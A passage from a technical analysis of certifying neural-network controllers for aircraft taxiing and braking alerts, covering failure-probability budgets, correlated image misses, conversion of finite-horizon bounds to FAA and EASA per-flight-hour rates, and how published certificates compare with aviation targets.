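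An assessor can add certified bounds under an OR gate, because the probability that at least one event happens is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Under an AND gate, the assessor has to show that the events are independent before multiplying the bounds. The FAA describes a common mode analysis for this purpose, in which engineers look for shared causes such as a design error or a maintenance mistake.

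The allowance also has to cover all operating conditions. Denney and Pai take a target of 10⁻⁶ lateral overruns per taxi operation and suppose that a tenth of operations are in the wet, low-visibility conditions described above. They set a limit of 10⁻⁵ overruns per operation in those conditions. At that rate, these operations alone would use up the entire target, leaving nothing for the other nine tenths.

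*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) uses hazard analysis and a fault tree to assign a learned function both a development assurance level and a failure probability. In its notional example, failing to detect a runway is a major failure condition with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. The network in that example does not operate the aircraft's controls, and conventional systems monitor its output. The taxi controller steers the aircraft directly, so an assessor could not reuse the 10⁻⁴ limit for it.

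### A budget for a braking alert

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) allocates a failure budget down to the level of individual camera images. Its example is an emergency braking system that uses a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs at an airport. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area. The pilots' lookout remains the main protection, so a missing warning is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

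The budget comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), whose fault tree allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses. Halving this for an average of two signs per flight gives 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai uses that as the objective per taxi operation, although dividing by the number of signs would normally give a figure per sign.

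Pai gives a top taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s² and a detection distance of 85 m. At 30 knots the aircraft covers 46 m while the pilot reacts and another 20 m while braking, which leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system decides from a window of 12 images, so the camera has to supply roughly ten images a second.

The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it takes 7 misses to lose the warning. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, then

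probability of a missed sign = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, for which the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that overlooks one image in ten would thus be good enough, because the system combines 12 of them.

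The answer depends heavily on the statistical model. Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, an approximation suited to rare events, and arrived at a miss rate of up to 0.19 with a threshold of 5 detections. Pai's formula gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ for that miss rate and threshold, twice the objective.

Pai also limits the share of misses in a window to 0.187, which is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, all divided by 12. This would be too strict as a limit on every window, because it allows two misses but not three, and a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would have three or more in about one window in nine.

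The number of test images comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Pai wants the measured miss rate to be within 0.012 of the true one, which is half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, except with probability 0.001. This takes

ln(2/0.001)/(2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 independent samples.

If a network misses 10 percent of these images, its true miss rate would then be at most 0.112. Pai notes that other methods need fewer samples, and a normal approximation would need about 6,800. However, the test alone leaves a 0.001 chance of being misled about the network, which is five times the failure probability the objective allows.

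### When misses come together

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. They show the same sign in the same light within 1.2 seconds, so glare that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. Paul and colleagues report evidence of such a shared effect in a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from images. Its squared error was 15.7 on night images and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other conditions, although its training data included all these conditions. Every image in a night-time taxi would share that disadvantage.

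To see how much this matters, suppose that the miss rate varies from one sign to the next but still averages 0.1. If it follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, the calculation gives these results:

| Correlation between misses in one window | Probability of a missed sign | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Pai's assumption) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
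| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | Just within it |
| 0.05 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 11 times too high |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 times too high |
| 0.3 | 0.044 | About 220 times too high |
| 1 (all 12 images or none) | 0.1 | 500 times too high |

Even a correlation of 0.01 uses up nearly all of the margin. At that level, the miss rate typically varies between 7 and 13 percent from sign to sign, which would be remarkably consistent for a camera that works in sun, rain and darkness. At a correlation of 0.1, the network would need an average miss rate of about 0.9 percent, one eleventh of Pai's requirement.

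Pai defends the independence assumption on the grounds that it serves only to set the requirements, which the team must then verify with realistic, correlated images. This is a sound defence of the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴, because a team can test that objective on whole approaches to a sign. The requirement of 0.1 per image is still inadequate, because a network can meet it while the system misses far too many signs. For a given average miss rate, clustered misses are worse than independent ones, so requirements derived from random misses are not necessarily safe, as Pai claims they are on the grounds that random misses lie between the best and worst possible behaviour.

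Testing whole approaches also takes more work. Showing a failure probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per approach at 99.9 percent confidence would require the system to confirm the sign in about 34,500 independent approaches without a failure. That is more than Pai's 26,393 samples, and each approach supplies 12 images.

The same objection applies to the taxi certificate, because its model draws a new disturbance at every step. Independent errors in the position estimate largely cancel out over a few seconds, but under the taxi model's steering law, a network that always overestimates p by 2 m makes the aircraft settle 2 m to one side of the line. An assessor should therefore check whether the model lets errors persist from step to step, for instance by including the lighting as a state variable.

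### Whether software can have a failure probability

Giving the neural controller a figure of 2 × 10⁻⁶ in a fault tree departs from conventional practice, which assigns software a development assurance level instead of a number. Fault trees normally contain failure rates only for hardware, and Pai explains that the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid quantitative reliability. On this view, a deterministic program either contains mistakes or does not, and the developer's job is to find and remove any mistakes.

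Pai accepts that a trained network is deterministic and puts the randomness in its inputs. Let Pr(x) be the probability of meeting input x in service. Then

failure probability = the sum of Pr(x) over all inputs x that the network gets wrong.

If a network misreads the centreline only in low sun, and one image in 2,000 has low sun, its failure probability is 0.0005 per image. Pai proves that for a yes-or-no classifier the failure probability equals the generalisation error, the standard measure of how often a network is wrong on new data. *AI Safety* (2025) connects the performance metrics of such classifiers to their failure modes to set safety requirements on the metrics.

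*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a group that includes Airbus, Thales and Renault, instead places the randomness in the algorithm, calling learned algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and conventional ones essentially deterministic. Chance affects training through the choice of examples and often through the initial weights. But once the developers freeze the weights, the network is as deterministic as any other program, and its failure frequency in service depends on the inputs it encounters.

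Pai's definition applies equally to conventional software. A hand-written steering program with a mistake that affects one input in a million also has a failure frequency, so determinism alone is a weak reason to reject a failure probability. There are two stronger, practical objections. First, the probability depends on the network's surroundings as well as the network itself. If a network fails on one taxi in 1,000 at night and one in 100,000 by day, an airline that moves from 10 percent night operations to 50 percent raises the average failure probability almost fivefold without changing the software. Second, someone has to estimate Pr(x), including for the rarest inputs. A test campaign can do that well enough for an objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but not for 10⁻⁹. Kläs and colleagues' case for numerical targets is therefore strongest where the objective is lenient.

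A certificate for a neural controller uses the same idea as Pai's definition, with random disturbances in place of random inputs, so an assessor who enters its bound in a fault tree accepts that software can have a failure probability. An assessor who rejects this idea can leave the number out and still use the proof as evidence that the controller meets its requirements in the model. Paul and colleagues take a similar approach for their runway system. They list two ways the network itself can fail, by misreading a slightly distorted image or by receiving input unlike its training data, and address both through structured safety arguments without assigning probabilities.

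## Converting a finite-horizon probability into a rate per hour

The taxi certificate bounds the failure probability at 0.01 over ten seconds, while the aviation scale sets limits per flight hour. The conversion takes only multiplication and division, but the result depends on how long the controller runs during a flight, whether ten-second windows can be joined end to end, and which number of hours goes in the denominator.

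### From steps to flight hours

1. Multiply the number of steps by the step length. For the taxi controller, 100 steps of 0.1 seconds make a window of 10 seconds.
2. Divide the controller's working time per flight by the length of a window. Ten minutes of taxiing contain 60 windows.
3. Combine the windows into a failure probability per flight. Adding gives 60 × 0.01 = 0.60. Multiplying the 60 safety probabilities gives a failure bound of 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.45.
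4. Divide by the flight hours. With an average flight of two hours, 0.45 per flight becomes 0.23 per flight hour.

If the assessor adds the windows, the whole conversion is

failures per flight hour ≤ ε × t / (N × Δt × T),

where ε is the certified failure bound, t the working time per flight, N the number of steps, Δt the step length (in the same unit as t) and T the number of flight hours. The third and fourth steps need some care, because the assessor has to justify joining the windows and the FAA does not always accept the average flight length as T.

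### The FAA's average flight

The FAA also uses four steps. The applicant estimates the length and phases of an average flight, calculates the probability of the failure condition on such a flight, averages this over all flights in the relevant period (the aircraft's life, for example), and divides by the average flight length. That length includes taxiing at both airports where appropriate. If the two hours in the example exclude taxiing, the average flight lasts 2.17 hours and the 0.23 drops to 0.21.

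A component's failure rate may differ between phases and may be zero in some of them. If a check has shown that the component works at the start of the flight, then

probability of failure on the flight = 1 − exp(−(λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ + …)),

where λ₁ is the average failure rate in phase 1, T₁ is the length of that phase, and so on. The taxi controller has a rate of zero in every phase except taxiing. A failure probability of 0.01 per ten seconds corresponds to a constant rate of 3.62 per hour, and over a sixth of an hour the formula gives 0.45, the same as multiplying the windows.

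For a condition such as leaving the taxiway, which can occur only in one phase of flight, the FAA considers only the "at risk" time, when the aircraft may be subject to the effect of the failure. The limit then applies per flight, and the applicant divides the probability by one hour, regardless of the flight's length. The taxi controller's bound is therefore 0.45 per flight hour.

### Does the 2024 appendix work?

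MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* argues that the FAA garbled the calculation when it revised its draft, and that nobody can carry it out as written. Its writer also co-wrote the latest update to ARP 4761, the industry's guide to safety assessment methods.

The FAA's *Draft AC 25.1309-1B* (2022) used one averaging formula for all cases, which adds the probabilities of the failure condition on each of N flights and divides the sum by N. The final version keeps this formula for components checked before the flight. For components whose state is unknown, it replaces the sum with the probability that the component has failed by the end of a flight. It does not specify which flight, so the formula has no definite result.

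The probability that a hidden fault is present on the last of N flights differs from the average over all N. Suppose the fault arises with probability 10⁻⁵ per flight and mechanics check for it every 1,000 flights. By the last flight before the check, the fault is present with a probability of about 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives 10⁻⁵, the chance that the fault arises on a given flight. The chance that it is present on a given flight averages about 0.005, or 500 times as much. The larger figure is the relevant one because the aircraft remains exposed until someone finds the fault.

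Applicants can still use the published version for the taxi controller, although MathPages concludes that they cannot use it for any compliance demonstration. The network's weights are the same on every flight, and a failure happens when the conditions of a particular flight trigger a mistake, which becomes apparent as the aircraft leaves the taxiway. No such failure carries over unnoticed from an earlier flight, so the intact averaging formula applies. The defect matters when the failure condition also involves a hidden fault, such as a backup that has stopped working. In that case, an applicant can propose the older formula, because the FAA presents its circular as one acceptable method among others.

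### One hour or the whole flight

The division by one hour is in the final version of the FAA document. In Appendix F of the 2022 draft, the FAA told applicants to evaluate such conditions per flight "instead of normalizing" them. MathPages also rejects the one-hour rule but wrongly attributes its wording to the draft.

The case against the rule rests on the purpose of dividing by flight length. According to MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, the division lets one limit serve both short-range and long-range aircraft, and the quantity to be limited is deaths per passenger mile. Suppose an aircraft carries k passengers at speed V for T hours per flight and has c catastrophes per flight. Then

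deaths per passenger mile = kc / (kVT) = c / (VT).

Large airliners all cruise at about 500 mph, so the risk per mile is proportional to c/T, where c is the risk per flight and T is the flight's duration. This holds regardless of when during the flight the risk occurs, so even a risk from taxiing is divided by the full duration.

The argument for dividing by flight length is sound if the aim is to limit deaths per mile. But it would allow an aircraft with ten-hour flights to run off the taxiway ten times as often per taxi as one with one-hour flights. Ground crew bear the risk of each taxi and get no benefit from the hours in cruise, so the FAA's rule of dividing by one hour suits them better. That rule is more lenient for very short flights, though. If the average flight lasts half an hour, it gives half the rate that dividing by flight length would.

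MathPages reports that Europe doesn't use the one-hour rule. The limits in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* match the American ones, but the taxi certificate would convert to 0.45 per flight hour in the United States and 0.23 in Europe.

### Three uses of the taxi controller

The bound per flight hour depends heavily on how the aircraft uses the controller.

| Use | Windows per flight | Failure bound per flight | Per flight hour, dividing by 2 hours | Per flight hour, dividing by one hour |
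|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per flight, for ten seconds | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Throughout the taxi | 60 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Continuously, for the whole flight | 720 | 0.999 | About 3.6 failures | Does not apply |

Even with a single use per flight, such as a short manoeuvre to line up with the runway, the bound is at least five times the limit for a minor failure condition.

If the controller runs continuously, the flight length cancels out because the operating time grows in proportion to it. An hour contains 360 windows, each with a failure probability of at most 0.01, so the expected number of failures is at most 3.6 per hour. This assumes that someone resets the system to its starting set after each failure. The probability of at least one failure in an hour is at most 0.97. This bound is consistent with anything from a controller that never fails to one that fails in 97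 hours out of 100, so it gives almost no information about the controller.

The team can also work backwards from the target to the failure probability it would have to certify for each ten-second window of taxiing.

| Severity class | Limit per flight hour | Needed per window, dividing by 2 hours | Needed per window, dividing by one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
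| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

These figures assume that the controller can use the entire allowance for the failure condition. If the team instead used the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight from the fault tree for leaving the pavement, it would need a failure probability of 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per window, and the certified 0.01 is 300,000 times higher.

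The choice between the two divisors changes these results by a factor of two. The step length can matter more, and a certificate that gives only the number of steps can't be converted to an hourly rate without it. If the controller acted 100 times a second, 100 steps would cover one second instead of ten. The taxi would then contain 600 windows, and a bound of 0.01 for each would allow 36 failures per hour in continuous use, ten times as many as before. The rate would rise because the certificate covers a tenth of the time, not because the faster controller is more dangerous. The team would also need a new proof, because the step length appears in the equations of motion and changing it changes the model.

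### When windows can be joined

The taxi certificate covers runs that begin in its starting set. It bounds the chance that the aircraft enters the unsafe set during the next ten seconds, but it does not limit where in the safe set the aircraft is at the end of that window. If the aircraft is then outside the starting set, the certificate does not apply to the next ten-second window.

Suppose the starting set extends 1 m to each side of the centreline, and the controller has a fault that makes the aircraft drift sideways at 5 cm per second. In ten seconds it drifts half a metre, so from any starting state it stays well within the 8 m limit, and a certificate could correctly give a failure probability of zero. Joining 60 such windows would give a probability of zero for the whole taxi, even though the aircraft would leave the taxiway within three minutes.

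To extend the bound over consecutive windows, the team has to certify a stronger event: the aircraft stays out of the unsafe set for 100 steps and is back in the starting set at step 100. Suppose this fails with probability at most ε from every state in the starting set. After a successful window, the aircraft is back in that set, so the bound applies again. If the disturbances in each window are independent of those before, k consecutive windows all succeed with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. The drifting controller would fail this test, because an aircraft that starts 0.8 m off the line on the side it drifts towards ends the window 1.3 m off.

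Including the return can make the certified figure much worse. If the aircraft's distance from the line settles into a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the aircraft ends about 4.6 percent of windows more than 1 m away. The failure bound for the stronger event is then at least about 0.046, even if the aircraft never comes near the edge. Widening the starting set to 2.5 m would cut this share to about 6 × 10⁻⁷, but the certificate would then have to hold for an aircraft that starts 2.5 m off the line.

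A reach-avoid certificate does not automatically show that the aircraft returns to the starting set. Mazouz and colleagues count a run as successful if it is in the goal set at any step up to the horizon, including step zero. If the goal set were the same as the starting set, every run would succeed at step zero. One solution is to divide the taxi into legs, each ending when the aircraft has covered 100 m and is inside the starting set of the next leg. A ten-minute taxi at 5 m/s would have 30 legs, so a failure bound of 0.01 per leg would add up to 0.30 per taxi.

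The assessor must also check how the first window begins. If the pilot engages the controller while the aircraft is still turning off the runway, the aircraft may start outside the certified set, and the probability of that adds to the bound. The argument fails if disturbances persist from one window to the next, as a dirty lens would. Confidence does not fall as the number of windows grows, provided they all use the same bound. A sample-based bound that holds for one window holds for all 60, so the assessor counts β only once.

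### Adding and multiplying

The union bound adds the failure probabilities of the windows. It needs a valid bound on each window's failure probability, but makes no assumption about how failures in different windows are related. Multiplying the safety probabilities requires the stronger condition that each window fails with probability at most ε whatever happened in the earlier windows, provided none of them failed.

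The difference matters when failures tend to exclude one another. Suppose every taxi route crosses exactly one patch of strong shadow, which is equally likely to fall in any of the 60 windows and makes the controller fail with probability 0.6. Each window then has an overall failure probability of 0.01. Adding these gives the correct probability of a failure during the taxi, 0.60, whereas multiplying the windows' success probabilities implies a failure probability of only about 0.45. The joined certificate avoids this error because its bound holds after any successful history in the model, which an average failure rate from tests does not guarantee.

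Fault tree analysts face the same choice when several combinations of faults can each cause a failure condition. The exact formula for n overlapping combinations has 2ⁿ − 1 terms, more than a billion for 30 combinations, so analysts often use the simple sum as a conservative approximation, as MathPages explains. For fault trees that contain only AND and OR gates, multiplying also gives a valid upper bound, because combinations with shared faults tend to occur together. When the probabilities are small, this bound is only slightly tighter than the sum. For 60 windows at 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ each, the two differ by about five parts in a million.

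The union bound also lets the team apply results from short test runs to a whole taxi, provided the runs are representative of every part of it. If the team picks ten-second windows at random from complete taxis in service, the failure probability per taxi is at most 60 times the average per window. But if it starts every test run on the centreline, the results do not cover the states in which later windows begin.

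Short runs do not save test time either. A bound of 0.01 per taxi requires a bound of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per window. Establishing that at 99.9999 percent confidence takes about 83,000 failure-free windows, or 230 hours of taxiing. Testing 1,375 complete taxis without a failure gives the same 0.01 bound in 229 hours and avoids the question of how to join windows.

### Certificates with an allowance per step

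Some certificates can cover a longer run without joining windows. The additive bound has a fixed term for the start, counted once per run, and an allowance for each step. Multiplying the allowance by the number of steps in an hour gives a rate per hour.

The taxi certificate's bound of 0.01 consists of 0.005 for the start and 0.00005 for each of the 100 steps. At 36,000 steps per hour, the per-step allowance is equivalent to 1.8 failures per hour of operation. Extending the certificate to a ten-minute taxi, which has 6,000 steps, gives a bound of about 0.31. Adding the bounds for 60 separate windows gives 0.60, because it counts the 0.005 for the start 60 times, and it also requires the system to return to the starting set before each new window. A time-varying certificate cannot be extended in this way, because the team would have to compute another function for every extra step.

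Splitting the bound into its two parts also shows what the team needs to improve. The fixed part, 0.005 for the start, already exceeds the limit of 0.001 per flight for a minor condition, so reducing the allowance per step would not be enough. For a major condition, the allowance could be at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per step even if the fixed part were zero. That corresponds to 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour of taxiing, six times the limit per flight, because each flight includes only a sixth of an hour of taxiing.

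### Certificates for a whole mission

If the allowance per step is zero, the reach-avoid bound of Mazouz and colleagues holds for an unlimited horizon. The bound then applies per mission, however long the mission takes, so converting it into an hourly rate requires the number of missions per hour. The warehouse robot, certified to complete a trip with probability at least 0.88, could fail on average up to 2.4 times an hour if it made 20 trips an hour, but only up to 0.005 times an hour if it made one trip a day.

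For the taxi controller, a mission might run from the gate to the runway or from the runway to the gate. If a certificate gave a success probability of at least 0.99 for each, the failure bound would be 0.02 per flight. This is far below the 0.45 from joining ten-second windows, although both certificates could be described as "99 percent safe". The mission figure may overstate the danger, because an aircraft that stops safely and never reaches its goal counts as a failure.

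A failure probability per mission needs no conversion to a rate per hour if the target is also a probability per use. Kläs and colleagues give manual safety shutdown as an example of such a target.

### The worst start and the average flight

The certified figure holds for the worst starting state, whereas the FAA target is an average over the whole fleet. A worst-case bound is a valid upper limit on that average, but it can be far too high. Suppose the failure bound is 0.01 at the edge of the starting set and 0.0001 near the centreline, and only one window in a hundred begins at the edge. The bound averaged over all windows is then about 0.0002, one fiftieth of the worst-case bound.

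To claim the lower figure, the assessor needs the certificate function and evidence of where windows begin in service. Records from one airport may not apply to another with sharper turns. The gain also depends on the type of certificate. In the additive taxi certificate, only the 0.005 for the start can fall. The allowance per step still leaves a bound of 0.005 per window, even if the aircraft begins every window on the centreline, where the function is zero.

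A calculation based on the average flight can also understate the risk. The FAA requires a better model if the failure probability on a typical flight, divided by its length, is likely to differ significantly from the average rate over the fleet's life. It gives the example of a fluid leak that becomes critical only on flights longer than average. Taxi length could matter in the same way. Suppose half of all flights taxi for 5 minutes and half for 15, and the camera lens gets dirty during the taxi, so the failure probability per window is 10⁻⁷ for the first ten minutes and 10⁻⁵ after that. A calculation for the average ten-minute taxi gives 6 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, which is within the limit for a major condition. The true average over all flights is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 26 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the last five minutes of the long taxis.

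## How far published certificates are from the targets

The taxi certificate is invented, but its probability of 0.99 is within the range of published results. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers certified neural and simpler controllers with probabilities mostly between 0.9 and 0.99, usually for models with two or three state variables. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight corresponds to a probability of 0.999999999.

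### Results from 2022 to 2026

In the table, a mission is one run from the starting set to the goal set.

| System and controller | Source | State variables | Certified probability | Horizon | Simulated success | Computing time | Implied failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, neural | Žikelić and colleagues | 2 | 0.921 | Unlimited | – | Up to 3 hours | 0.079 per mission |
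| Inverted pendulum, neural | Neustroev and colleagues | 2 | 0.9 | Unlimited | – | 48 seconds of checking | 0.1 per mission |
| Tilt-rotor aircraft, neural | *Training with Hard Constraints* | 3 | 0.95 | Unlimited | 1.0 | 23 hours | 0.05 per mission |
| Random-growth benchmark, linear | *Training with Hard Constraints* | 5 | 0.95 | Unlimited | – | 32 hours | 0.05 per mission |
| Overtaking car, neural | Casablanca and colleagues | 3 | 0.537 | 5 steps | 0.95 to 1.0 | 94 minutes | 0.46 per 5 steps |
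| Linearised aircraft, linear | Mazouz and colleagues | 3 | 0.99 | 30 steps (3 seconds) | 0.99 | 19 minutes | 0.01 per mission, or 12 per hour if repeated without a break |
| Temperature of two rooms, linear | Mazouz and colleagues | 2 | 0.91 | 10 steps (50 minutes) | 0.93 | 46 minutes | 0.09 per mission, or 0.11 per hour |
| Pendulum with a noisy sensor, optimising controller | *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* | 2 | At most 0.95 | – | Above the certified value | – | At least 0.05 per run |

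Žikelić and colleagues were the first to guarantee, with a chosen probability and no time limit, that a general nonlinear system reaches its goal safely. Neustroev and colleagues, working in continuous time, certified with probability 0.9 that a pendulum reaches the goal set safely, and with probability 0.9 that it stays there after its final arrival, so the chance of both is at least 0.8.

The tilt-rotor, a model of NASA's XV-15, is the neural example closest to a real aircraft. The XV-15 takes off with its rotors pointing upwards and tilts them forward to fly like an aeroplane. The model's three state variables are airspeed, flight path angle and rotor angle, and the controller takes the aircraft from near-hover to forward flight. The unsafe set begins near the edges of the model's range, for example at a flight path angle of 19 degrees, so entering it is not necessarily an accident.

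Results are weaker for collision avoidance and taxiing. Žikelić and colleagues certified a probability of 0.904 for an agent steering around two obstacles. For taxiing, Păsăreanu and colleagues analyzed TaxiNet for only four steps.

A certified failure bound may be far above a target because the proof is loose, the horizon is short, or the researchers chose an easy threshold and stopped when they reached it. The modeled system may also actually fail that often, in which case a better proof would not lower the bound.

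### How loose the bounds are

If a system fails often enough, simulation can show how much of its certified failure bound comes from actual failures and how much from a loose proof. Mazouz and colleagues simulated a two-variable linear system 1,000 times and found a success rate of 0.96, compared with the certified 0.95. Allowing for sampling error, the true failure probability is between about 0.03 and 0.05, so even a perfect proof would lower the failure bound by less than a factor of two. For their aircraft, the certified and simulated success rates are both 0.99. Almost all of the gap between these systems and an aviation target therefore comes from failures in the model rather than loose proofs.

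The remedy in such cases is a better controller. A similar system reached its goal in only 19 percent of runs. When the optimiser designed a controller together with the certificate, the simulated success rate rose to 95 percent and the certified probability to 93 percent.

Their proofs are this tight because the certificate changes with time. With a single fixed polynomial of degree 20, the certified probability for the aircraft was 0.00, although the aircraft succeeds in 99 percent of simulated runs. Using a separate polynomial of degree 6 for each remaining step raised this to 0.99. The result also depends on the exact conditions the certificate must meet. On a system with one state variable, polynomials of degree 10 certified 0.17 under the 2022 conditions of Žikelić and colleagues and 0.96 under the relaxed conditions of Mazouz and colleagues.

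LUCID, the tool that Casablanca and colleagues built for systems known only from data, gives much looser bounds. On two nonlinear benchmarks with two state variables, it certified success probabilities of 0.63 and 0.52 over five steps, while simulations from selected starting states succeeded in about 95 to 100 percent of runs. Some of the difference arises because the certificate has to cover the worst starting state. But the bounds also include a fixed term for the start, 0.18 in the first benchmark and 0.29 in the second. This term is slack, because a system that has not yet taken a step cannot have failed, and it comes entirely from the shape of the certificate function.

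The tool's settings also affect the certified probability, though they don't change the system's real risk. For the first benchmark, the reported certified probabilities for the same system range from 0.45 to 0.63, depending on how finely the tool approximates the certificate and how it smooths the data.

Over five steps, random disturbances shift the overtaking car sideways by only about 0.02 units in total, while the nearest unsafe area is 5 units from the starting set. Its steering would therefore almost certainly be the cause of any failure within five steps, and the car would fail in nearly every run from that starting state. The certificate nevertheless allows a failure probability of 0.46.

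The simplest example is small enough to calculate by hand. A number starts between −0.5 and 0.5. At each step it is halved and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added, and it must stay between −0.9 and 0.9 for 15 steps. Failure at the first step from the worst start requires a noise value of 0.65, or 6.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Later steps add very little to this probability. LUCID certifies a failure bound of 0.069, which is more than a billion times higher.

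Most of that factor comes from not knowing the noise distribution. The tool had 1,000 recorded transitions. Without further assumptions, that many failure-free trials support a bound of about 0.003 per step at 95 percent confidence, or 0.045 over 15 steps. In the two nonlinear benchmarks, the same reasoning gives about 0.015 over five steps, but the certified failure bounds are 0.37 and 0.48, so the proof loosens these bounds far more than the shortage of data does. In all these benchmarks, Casablanca and colleagues certify only the model learned from the data, without the extra margin that would extend the guarantee to the real system.

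### When the simulation never fails

A simulated success rate of 1.0 is consistent with a failure probability of up to 0.03 after 100 runs, or 0.003 after 1,000. *Training with Hard Constraints* reports a rate of 1.0 for the tilt-rotor but not the number of runs. If there were 1,000, the certified bound of 0.05 would be at least 17 times the true failure probability. It could also be 50 million times the true value, because a controller that fails once in a billion missions would almost certainly produce the same simulation result.

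In the model's equations, random disturbances change the flight path angle by about 0.1 degrees in one second, and their effect grows with the square root of time. If the transition to forward flight took a minute and nothing corrected the angle, its standard deviation would reach about 0.8 degrees. The aircraft starts at least 8.5 degrees from the unsafe angle, or 11 standard deviations. Unless the aircraft's dynamics amplify the disturbances considerably, its true failure probability in the model is probably far below 0.05. A proof would still have to establish this, since the aircraft quickly becomes unstable if its control inputs are held constant.

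Simulation is therefore most useful for checking weak certificates. If a controller fails in 40 of 1,000 runs, there is no point in trying to prove that it is safe with probability 0.999. Showing whether a controller with no observed failures meets a failure limit of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹ requires a proof, a much larger test or a rare-event simulation.

### What a short horizon costs

Four of the eight results have no time limit, so the horizon does not widen the gap for them as long as one mission covers the whole period of use. The result for the linearised aircraft covers three seconds. Ten minutes would take 200 such windows, which raises the expected number of failures by a factor of 200, or 2.3 orders of magnitude.

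That loss is avoidable, because Mazouz and colleagues also certified the same aircraft at 0.99 with no time limit on the guarantee, and the computation took under five minutes. They let the certificate change for the first 20 steps, then required it to satisfy a condition that holds for all later steps.

Extending the finite version would take far more computing time, because its worst-case time grows with the cube of the number of steps. The measured times fit this well, with 30 steps taking 19 times as long as 10. At that rate, a certificate for the 6,000 steps of a ten-minute taxi would take about 250 years.

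A longer horizon can even raise the certified probability when the system has a goal to reach. For the aircraft, it was 0.55 over 10 steps, 0.82 over 20 and 0.99 over 30, because the aircraft often did not have enough time to reach its goal in the shorter runs.

The bounds from LUCID, by contrast, weaken quickly as the time horizon grows. On the two nonlinear benchmarks, the allowance is about 0.04 per step, and the certified probability of safety falls to zero after roughly 20 steps. If each step were a tenth of a second, the guarantee would run out after two seconds. At that step length, covering a ten-minute taxi would take 1,200 five-step windows, which would widen the gap to the target by about three orders of magnitude.

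### Thresholds chosen for convenience

Žikelić and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported the highest that succeeded within three hours. Their figures therefore reflect what the method could do, although chance in training also affected them. For one system, they certified 0.933 with a well-trained initial controller but 0.967 when they started from a poorly trained one and let the method repair it.

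Later studies often fixed the threshold in advance. Neustroev and colleagues set it at 0.9 for both of their systems, and their program stops as soon as it has proved that figure. *Training with Hard Constraints* certified 0.95 for the same neural pendulum controller, so 0.9 was not the highest figure that could be proved. It then used 0.95 in every other experiment with a full proof. The paper also describes raising the threshold in stages from a low value, but the stages end at the chosen figure.

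A second method in the same paper suggests how much higher the certified probabilities could be. It checks the certificate's conditions at a million sampled states instead of everywhere, and maximises the probability instead of fixing it. It reached 0.997 for the pendulum and 0.999991 for a two-variable version of the random-growth benchmark, in which the noise is proportional to the state. Both systems had a full proof only for 0.95.

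*Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* studies a controller that estimates the pendulum's state from noisy measurements. The designers chose to allow a probability of 0.05 that the estimate strays too far from the true state at some point in the run. Because the proof adds this allowance to the failure bound, no improvement elsewhere in the proof could raise the certified probability of safety above 0.95. A smaller allowance would raise this limit, but would require keeping the estimated state further from the edge of the safe set.

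Computing time may explain some of the modest thresholds. For the random-growth benchmark, the full proof took 14 seconds with two state variables and 32 hours with five, so each added variable multiplied the time by about 20 on average. At that rate, a proof with six variables would take nearly four weeks, and a higher threshold would take longer still.

The highest fully proved probability among these and the earlier results is 0.999999, or a failure bound of 10⁻⁶. Badings and colleagues reached it with logarithmic certificates on small systems with bounded noise. The tilt-rotor's failure bound of 0.05 is about 7.7 orders of magnitude above the 10⁻⁹ target. If the logarithmic method worked as well on the tilt-rotor as on those small systems, it would lower that bound by about 4.7 orders of magnitude, leaving a gap of about 3.

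For neural controllers with a full proof, the choice of threshold probably accounts for more of the gap than the horizon does. The figure of 4.7 is a guess at what a determined attempt might gain, because the comparison is between different systems and the tilt-rotor's noise is unbounded. Loose proofs account for most of the gap in the nonlinear LUCID benchmarks, while real failures account for most of it in the systems that Mazouz and colleagues studied.

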